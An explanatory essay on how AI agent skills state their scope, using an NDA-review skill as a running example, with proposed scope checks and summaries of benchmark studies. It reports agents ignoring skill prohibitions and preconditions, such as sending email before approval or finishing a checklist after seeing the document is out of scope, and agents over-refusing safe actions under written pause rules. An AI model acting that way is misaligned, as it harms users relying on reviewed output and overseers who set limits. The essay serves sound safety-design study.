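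Such pauses don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. In other research it cites, people judged better when an assessment was framed as a question than when they received an explanation or no feedback. A contract report could ask, "Does this agreement make you responsible for another person's debts?"

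A pause might also help only because it slows people down. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026), a proposal for scientists who work with AI, recommends pauses before important decisions and calls for a trial comparing them with a generic checklist and with a delay of the same length. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) has a useful design for separating the effect of having to decide from the effect of having to give a reason. Students considered eight AI writing suggestions. One group of 65 had to accept or reject each suggestion and write a reason, while another 65 only had to decide.

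Researchers could test the gate in *nda-review* in the same way. Some users would only type "yes" when asked about attorney review, while others would have to name the attorney and write down what the two of them had decided. Planting errors in the reports would show whether the extra writing led to real checks or only to more convincing claims of having checked.

### What gates cost

Every gate takes time, and users spend some of it before they get any output. Each Claude for Legal plugin starts with a 10- to 20-minute interview about how the team works. According to the README, skipping this setup is the most common reason for generic output. Anthropic also offers a two-minute version, which is understandable because people may abandon a tool that takes too much effort before it helps them.

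Users can also start to ignore gates they see too often, as they do with warnings. At the error rates in the earlier invented example, a gate on every report would interrupt users 100 times to warn of about 5 errors. A gate only on out-of-scope documents would interrupt them 10 times and warn of 4 of those errors.

*Demand-draft* warns that "a blank-acknowledged checklist is worse than no checklist". That seems right when other people rely on the record, since they will think someone did the checks. But the skill also has an option to skip the checklist, meant for when someone has already completed it separately. Anthropic has the agent log each use of this option, which helps a firm find out later that the checklist was skipped but doesn't stop the letter.

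Adopters can also remove a gate. The README invites them to edit "the steps, the gates, the output format", and the licence allows it. For example, a clinic professor who discusses every case with students each week may not need a second approval queue, and *legal-clinic* makes a formal queue only one of three supervision options. But a client or colleague who receives the finished document can't tell which gates the adopter kept.

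Limits can also disappear when people condense a skill. *Claude for Legal*, a third party's self-described "compact adaptation" with the same name as Anthropic's set, reduces the original safeguards to a short list of general rules, including one against sending or signing anything without an explicit gate. The list keeps the principle but leaves the agent to work out details such as which clauses make a document more than an NDA.

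Skills-qa offers some protection against harmful changes by an author, because a person has to approve any update that changes a skill's stated purpose or its access to tools. Nothing similar protects users when an adopter deletes a gate from their own copy. Authors can reduce the risk by placing the limit in the output template as well as the instructions, so that a careless edit is less likely to remove both, but they can't stop an adopter from removing it deliberately.

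### Rewriting the NDA skill's disclaimer

The imagined legal team could replace the wording of its NDA skill as follows:

| Original line | Operative version | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Use when the user wants an NDA or other business agreement checked." | "Use for two-party NDAs under US state law, including documents called confidentiality agreements. Do not use for partnership, employment, sale or licence agreements." | Informs the agent before it opens the skill |
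| None | "Before using the checklist, quote the title, the parties and the governing-law clause. If any is missing, ask." | Informs the user and exposes mismatches |
| None | "If there are more than two parties, another country's law applies, or the main purpose is not confidentiality, stop. Give no findings. Explain which condition failed." | Prevents an out-of-scope report |
| "This is not legal advice." | "Start each report with: 'Checked only for the items listed below, using a checklist for two-party NDAs under US state law, last verified on 1 March 2026.'" | Informs everyone who receives the report |
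| None | "If that date is more than twelve months ago, put a warning above the findings." | Informs the user that the law may have changed |
| "A lawyer must review the result." | "List each clause that needs a decision, quote it, and leave a space for the lawyer's answer. Never write 'safe to sign'." | Reassigns the decision, with the material needed to make it |

The new description still helps salespeople who forget the word NDA, because it includes another name for the document. The team can keep "this is not legal advice" at the end if its lawyers want it there, but the procedure no longer depends on that sentence.

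With the new version, the owner abroad would learn that the document was a partnership agreement under another country's law and that the checklist had produced no findings. The agent could suggest questions for a local lawyer, labelled as its own and not the checklist's. The earlier example showed that a lawyer's fee of 500 was worth paying in this situation, and the owner would now have a specific reason to pay it.

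The stricter wording will sometimes exclude a document the checklist could have handled, such as a simple three-party NDA under New York law. The team can test a few of those and widen the scope if the results are good. The wording also works only if the agent recognises an out-of-scope document and obeys the instruction to stop, which an author can't take for granted. Even if the skill stops, the owner can ask again whether the agreement is safe to sign, and the agent may answer from general knowledge, without any checklist.

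## Can an agent use stated scope to judge whether its output is qualified?

An agent can use a scope statement to catch some of the documents a procedure wasn't meant for, which would have been enough to protect the owner abroad. But the agent still can't tell from the statement whether its report on a suitable document is correct. In recent tests, agents also often continued after reading the fact that should have stopped them. A scope check therefore probably works better as a separate step with a recorded answer than as a sentence the agent has to remember.

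Output counts as qualified here if the agent produced it under the conditions the author wrote the procedure for, and someone has done any review the procedure requires.

### A check in five steps

The following procedure combines rules from several recent proposals. Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence.

1. Split the scope text into separate conditions on the input, place, date, user, tools and stakes. If the author set no condition of some kind, leave that entry blank.
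2. Mark each condition as met, violated or unknown, and quote the evidence. Treat a blank as unknown.
3. Proceed if every condition is met. If one is unknown, proceed on a labelled assumption when a wrong guess would be easy to notice and undo, and otherwise ask. If one is violated, or nobody present can settle an unknown that matters, stop and hand off.
4. Attach the result to the output, so that every reader can see what the agent checked.
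5. Send the result along whenever another agent receives the output, and don't let that agent upgrade it without new evidence.

Authors can make step 1 easier by stating the tasks, objects and conditions a skill supports and the cases in which it does not apply, as Cheng and colleagues recommend. If they don't, the agent has to extract conditions from loose text and may invent some. *SkillZip* (2026), a method for compressing skill libraries, has extraction rules that guard against this. A precondition must block the work when false, and a field with no support in the text stays empty.

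The logic of step 2 comes from *KUPAS MASTER* (2026), a system that turns experts' experience into material agents can use. A set of conditions is false if any condition is false, true if all are true, and otherwise unknown. The agent may consider a procedure whose conditions are unknown, but may run it only when they are true. Step 3 is more lenient because an agent that had to resolve every blank first would rarely start.

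*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) matches the agent's response to the reason it paused. If information is missing, the agent asks for only that information. If it can't confirm a fact, it makes one limited attempt to check. If an action needs approval, it explains what it plans to do and waits. If none of this works, it hands over to a person and explains what it tried, which condition failed and what the person has to decide.

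The list includes stakes because, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out, an estimate of risk is not enough to decide what to do. As in the earlier cost example, the same chance of error can be acceptable for a small contract but not for a large one.

Here is how steps 1 and 2 might look if the owner abroad had the rewritten NDA skill and gave the agent the partnership agreement:

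| Condition | What the skill requires | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | An NDA | Violated | The title is "Partnership Agreement", and one clause divides the profits |
| Input | Two parties | Met | The first page names two partners |
| Place | US state law | Violated | The governing-law clause names another country |
| Date | Checklist verified in the past twelve months | Met | The author last verified it nine months ago |
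| User | A lawyer to decide the open points | Unknown | The owner hasn't mentioned one |
| Tools | Nothing stated | Unknown | None |
| Stakes | Nothing stated | Unknown | The owner plans to sign and might become liable for a partner's debts |

Two conditions are violated, so the agent stops at step 3. It doesn't need to ask about a lawyer first, because the answer couldn't change the result.

At step 4, the agent writes "Not reviewed" at the top of its reply, quotes the title and the governing-law clause, and gives no findings. It leaves the decision to the owner and includes a list of questions for a local lawyer.

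Step 5 matters if a second agent keeps the owner's task list. If that agent receives only "I compared the agreement with the NDA checklist", it might tick off "contract review". If it also receives the status "not reviewed", the reason for that status, and a note that only a lawyer's answer can change it, it has grounds to leave the task open.

When the agent lacks a fact it needs to judge scope, it can sometimes ask for that fact and continue. Suppose a US company gives the agent an ordinary NDA with no governing-law clause. The agent asks where the parties are based, learns that both are in Ohio, and continues, writing "Assumes Ohio law" at the top of the report.

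The agent also has to repeat the check as it works. *KUPAS MASTER* requires checks both at the start and before actions, because a new observation can undo a condition that was met earlier. For example, a document titled "Confidentiality Agreement" might turn out to contain a sale of shares on page 14.

### What the check would achieve

In the earlier invented example, 10% of the uses of a contract-review skill were out of scope. The skill got 40% of those wrong, and 1.1% of the rest. Suppose a scope check catches 80% of the out-of-scope uses and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 uses:

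| | Out of scope | In scope | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Passed | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Wrong reports among those passed | 8 | 9.4 | 17.4 |

The check flags 12.5% of uses, and 64% of those are out of scope. The error rate is about 2% among the uses it passes, down from 5% without the check.

More than half of the remaining errors are in reports on suitable documents. Even a perfect scope check would leave a 1.1% error rate, because a skill can produce errors on the kind of contract it was written for.

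*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) explains that two numbers describe a procedure that may decline to decide: its coverage and its error rate on the cases it accepts. Here, they are 87.5% and 2%. When a declined case goes to someone else, the outcome also depends on how well that person does. At the earlier prices, the total cost would be about 54 per use if users paid to check only the flagged reports, compared with 41 if the flags were perfect and 70 if users paid to check every report.

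A flag's usefulness depends heavily on how common misuse is. If only 2% of uses were out of scope, the same check would flag 65 uses in 1,000, and only 16 of those 65 would be out of scope. The legal team that wrote the skill would probably find the flags annoying, since nearly all its documents are suitable, but strangers who download the skill have more to gain from them.

### Preconditions, driving domains and chemical models

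Other fields have dealt with the same problem for decades. In software, the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer developed Design by Contract in the 1980s. Each routine has a precondition, which the code calling it must satisfy, and a postcondition, which is guaranteed to hold afterward if the precondition was met. A square-root routine might require a number that is not negative. If the caller supplies −4, there is no guarantee about what the routine will do.

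Several recent designs apply this idea to agents. *Loop Engineering* (2026) treats a skill as a versioned contract that specifies when it applies, what the agent must read first and when the agent must stop. *ContractSkill* (2026), for agents that use websites, gives preconditions and postconditions their own fields and has a program check each step against the page.

A program can easily test whether a number is negative, but deciding whether a document's main purpose is confidentiality takes judgement. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a way to combine these two kinds of check. For a tool T and a condition Pre, it defines a restricted tool, T|Pre, which works like T but runs only when Pre holds. An "expert tool" can ask a model a fixed question about a document and record the answer, and Pre can then depend on that answer. The restriction is strictly enforced, but it is only as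 accurate as the model's answer.

A self-driving car has an operational design domain, the conditions its makers designed it to drive in, which might include certain streets, speeds, weather and times of day. The domain applies throughout the journey, unlike a precondition that a program tests once, and the design must also cover what happens when the car leaves it. Under the standard SAE J3016, a car with Level 3 automation asks a person to take over, while one with Level 4 automation must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" by itself, for example by stopping safely.

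A Level 4 self-driving car can bring itself to a safe stop at the limit of its declared domain, without a driver taking over. The equivalent for a contract skill is to stop without giving findings. Level 4 is the better model for the owner abroad, who may have no lawyer ready to take over. But carmakers normally test extensively within the domain they declare, whereas a skill's author may not have tested it at all.

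Chemists who predict toxicity from a molecule's structure use a third approach, the applicability domain. Principles that OECD countries agreed in 2004 call for such models to have a defined one. Modellers usually estimate it from the chemicals they used to build the model. A common measure is leverage:

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

where x is a list of numbers describing the new chemical and X holds the same numbers for the original chemicals. A high h means that the new chemical is unlike them. A usual warning level is 3p/n, three times the average, where p is the number of parameters in the model and n the number of original chemicals. With 5 parameters and 100 chemicals, the warning level is 0.15.

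This method can flag a strange case that nobody thought to exclude, which a written scope statement can't do. A legal team could similarly keep the contracts it tested the skill on and use software to measure how much a new document differs from them. The partnership agreement would probably stand out. An NDA with one unusual and dangerous clause might not, because nearly all its text would resemble the tested contracts. The method also needs a record of test cases, which most public skills don't seem to have.

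*Skill-V* (2026) combines declared and learned limits. It keeps a description of what a skill is for separate from a set of testable conditions, and revises the conditions as agents gain experience with the skill. This works only if someone or something notices when the skill fails. Each revision gets a new version number, so people can trace how the limits changed.

### Tests on skills

An agent has to open a skill before it can check the skill's scope. *Skill-Use* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026, a different team from *SWE-Skills-Bench*) tested whether agents do so, using 79 real skills and 177 tasks. In Claude Code, GPT-5.5 opened the relevant skill in 97% of runs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1 did so in only 32%. Performance fell when the number of installed skills rose from one to ten, but changed little between ten and thirty. In most failures the agent opened no skill at all, and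 agents rarely chose the wrong one.

Choosing from thousands of skills is harder. *SkillRet* (2026), a benchmark with 4,392 test requests, concludes that finding the right skill in a large library is "far from solved". *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that agents often have to adapt a skill that only partly fits the task. The owner's agent also had a skill that only partly fit, but it should have stopped instead of adapting it.

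Han and colleagues also gave six models 53 tasks that overlapped with a skill's topic but did not need its procedure. Models that were good at following skills tended to be worse at ignoring them when they weren't needed, although six models are too few to establish a general pattern. All six opened the skill for some requests involving a document on a matching topic, a situation much like asking an NDA skill about a partnership agreement. Opening the skill does no harm if the agent then reads the scope and stops, but the test didn't measure whether the models did so.

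These tasks tested overlapping topics rather than explicit exclusions, and no published experiment appears to have measured how often agents obey a line such as "do not use for partnership agreements" in a skill's description. *SkillRevise* (2026) recommends such exclusions for skills that open too often, but the exclusions take up space. In *@Skills* (2026), Yin, Li and colleagues found that descriptions full of conditions about when to open or skip a skill used about 20 times as many tokens as plain ones. They estimate that an agent can choose reliably among fewer than a hundred installed skills, though they use this estimate to argue for their own method of delivering skills. A sensible compromise is to put the most likely misuse in the description and the remaining conditions at the top of the instructions.

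The evidence is better on whether agents obey limits after opening a skill. In Han and colleagues' tests, agents obeyed 46% to 72% of a skill's prohibitions, weighted by importance, depending on the model and harness. The prohibitions were mostly bans on particular operations, and the tasks were designed to make the forbidden shortcut tempting.

*SLBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined preconditions directly. Chen and colleagues built 86 tests from public skills, mainly for software work, and ran them on six models. An agent fails, for example, if it sends an email before anyone has approved it. The failure rate on precondition tests ranged from 38% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 86% for GPT-5.4-mini. Failures are probably less common in ordinary use, because Chen and colleagues selected cases with serious consequences and sometimes pressured the agent with phrases like "unblock this".

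Unclear writing only partly explained the failures. Three people read the skills behind 12 of them and found that a careful reader could work out the safe action every time. Making the conditions in those skills more prominent reduced violations from 11 of the 12 cases to 5. In another experiment, the agent wrote a checklist of the skill's conditions before starting and went through it again at the end. Violations fell from 11 to 4, but two of the three precondition cases still failed. Some of this improvement might have come from simply running the cases again, since the agent had already failed all 11.

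*Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) found that agents misapplied or ignored a skill's guidance in 10.0% of the cases where they had skills. Often the guidance was plausible, but the agent followed it mechanically, missed a condition or carried over an assumption that no longer held.

### Tests on other tasks

Most research on knowing when to stop does not involve skills, so its results apply to scope checks only by analogy. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions from 20 datasets, including questions with false premises or too little information. Training models to reason step by step made them 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models showed internal signs of recognising an unsolvable problem but often answered it anyway.

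*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to agents that use tools. It tested 17 models on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and decline or ask about the other. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. On average, models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed but only 59.1% of those they should have declined or asked about.

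Conflicting evidence was the hardest problem. The agent handled both versions correctly in 28% of these pairs, compared with 67% when it lacked a necessary tool. In some tasks, the warning sign appeared only after the agent had started work. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent had seen the sign in a tool's output and carried on. This suggests that an agent could read the title "Partnership Agreement" and still complete the NDA checklist.

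More capable models don't necessarily decline more reliably. Newer Claude and Gemini models in the study were better at declining than older ones, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models completed more tasks but declined less reliably. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) similarly found that the apparent gains from training models to abstain came largely from better answers rather than better decisions about when to abstain. Models released since these tests may do better.

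A separate check seems to help. In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) gave six models US tax cases with a fact removed or a contradiction added, such as a couple who file both jointly and separately. The four most accurate models usually noticed a missing fact, but in 63% to 76% of the contradictory cases they gave the original answer without flagging a problem.

When the researchers asked the same models only to check the facts, the models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions. Blocking the answer whenever this check found a contradiction reduced accuracy on sound cases by at most 5.1 percentage points across all six models. These figures are close to the 80% and 5% in the arithmetic above, but recognising that a contract is the wrong type may be easier or harder than spotting a contradiction in a tax case.

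Agents are also weak at asking for help. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removes or obscures several facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks, and gives agents a tool for asking a simulated person questions. Models solved 75% to 89% of tasks with full information, but only 4% to 24% when they had to decide what to ask. The test is strict, since an agent that misses one gap fails the whole task.

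In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the data but only 11% from the task description alone. This result supports repeating the scope check during the work. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask better questions, and it solved more tasks as a result.

The opposite mistake is to stop too often. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested agents on 120 actions they should have blocked and 24 they should have completed, in human resources and computer operations. Some agents had no special rules, some had a written instruction to pause when necessary, and some had a checkpoint in the software that ran before each tool. Three of the seven models show how much the results varied:

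| Model | Safeguard | Unsafe actions blocked | Safe actions completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 53.3% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4o | Written instruction | 83.3% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o | Software checkpoint | 90.0% | 91.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 61.7% | 29.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Written instruction | 75.8% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software checkpoint | 90.0% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | None | 68.3% | 70.8% |
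| GPT-5.4-mini | Written instruction | 77.5% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Software checkpoint | 90.0% | 83.3% |

With the written instruction, GPT-4o completed only one of the 24 safe actions. If its rates carried over to the contract skill, it would stop about 95% of all uses, and only about 9% of those stops would be justified. The checkpoint would stop about 17% of uses, and a little over half of those stops would be justified. These figures are rough because each safe action changes the completion rate by about four points. Even so, authors should probably test a scope check on suitable documents as well as unsuitable ones.

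The exact wording of a limit may matter less than where it appears. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within set boundaries while pursuing a goal, stated the same limits in a casual message and in a formal brief and found no significant difference in violations. In *SLBench*, where the limits appeared among other instructions in a skill file, making them more prominent seemed to help.

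### When the scope text is the problem

An agent can follow all five steps correctly and still get a bad result because the scope statement is missing or wrong. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which describes a library of 163 skills for researchers, found an explicit scope limit in only 10 of the instruction files. The library's README describes some areas, such as pathology, as research-only, but only some of the skills in those areas repeat the restriction. An agent that opens one of the others may see no limit, and would be wrong to conclude that the skill is suitable for treating patients.

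This is why step 2 treats a blank as unknown. Lists of exclusions have the same weakness. The list in the rewritten NDA skill doesn't mention loans, so an agent that checked only the exclusions might accept a loan agreement. The agent should first check whether the document fits the positive description, "two-party NDAs under US state law".

A skill's description of what it covers may claim too much. The imagined legal team might have seen NDAs from only three states and written "US state law" because it sounded natural. A language model can also write a convincing scope statement for a skill that nobody has tested. An agent can tell from a skill's dates that the text is old, but it can't tell from the wording alone whether anyone tested the stated limits. An author can add a line such as "tested on 40 NDAs from New York, Delaware and California", which an agent can compare with the document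 and report to the user.

The agent can also misread the document. A scanned contract may be missing its last page, or a document titled "NDA" may be something else. If the agent quotes its evidence for each condition, the user can catch some of these mistakes. Asking the agent for its confidence probably helps less, since research cited in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* found that a model's stated confidence is unreliable.

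### Passing the result to another agent

Many systems divide work among several agents, such as a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer. According to *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), each agent in such a chain typically receives only the previous one's text, without its sources or any measure of confidence. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes how later agents can therefore see what an earlier one decided but not how fragile the decision was. In the contract example, "probably fine if Ohio law applies" could become "fine" after two summaries.

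*Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that unsupported claims changed as agents passed them on, and that unsupported details could accumulate. The changes were larger in a chain of different models than in chains of the same model. The paper proposes storing each claim's support status, source, evidence and history separately from its wording. An agent could then reword a claim without changing its support status.

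*LProp* (2026) notes that passing on only a short confidence score leaves out the alternatives a later agent might need to reconsider, while passing on a full description adds computation to every later step. For a scope check, it is probably enough to pass on a few lines giving the status, any violated or unknown conditions with their evidence, and who can change the status. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) proposes a fuller record for each run, linking the skill, the decisions to use it and the evidence. That record could be stored for later investigation.

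A label can still get lost, or a later agent can ignore it. When the next step is hard to undo, the software should check the status itself. For example, the owner's signing tool could block any contract whose status is still "not reviewed", regardless of what the agents in between wrote about it.
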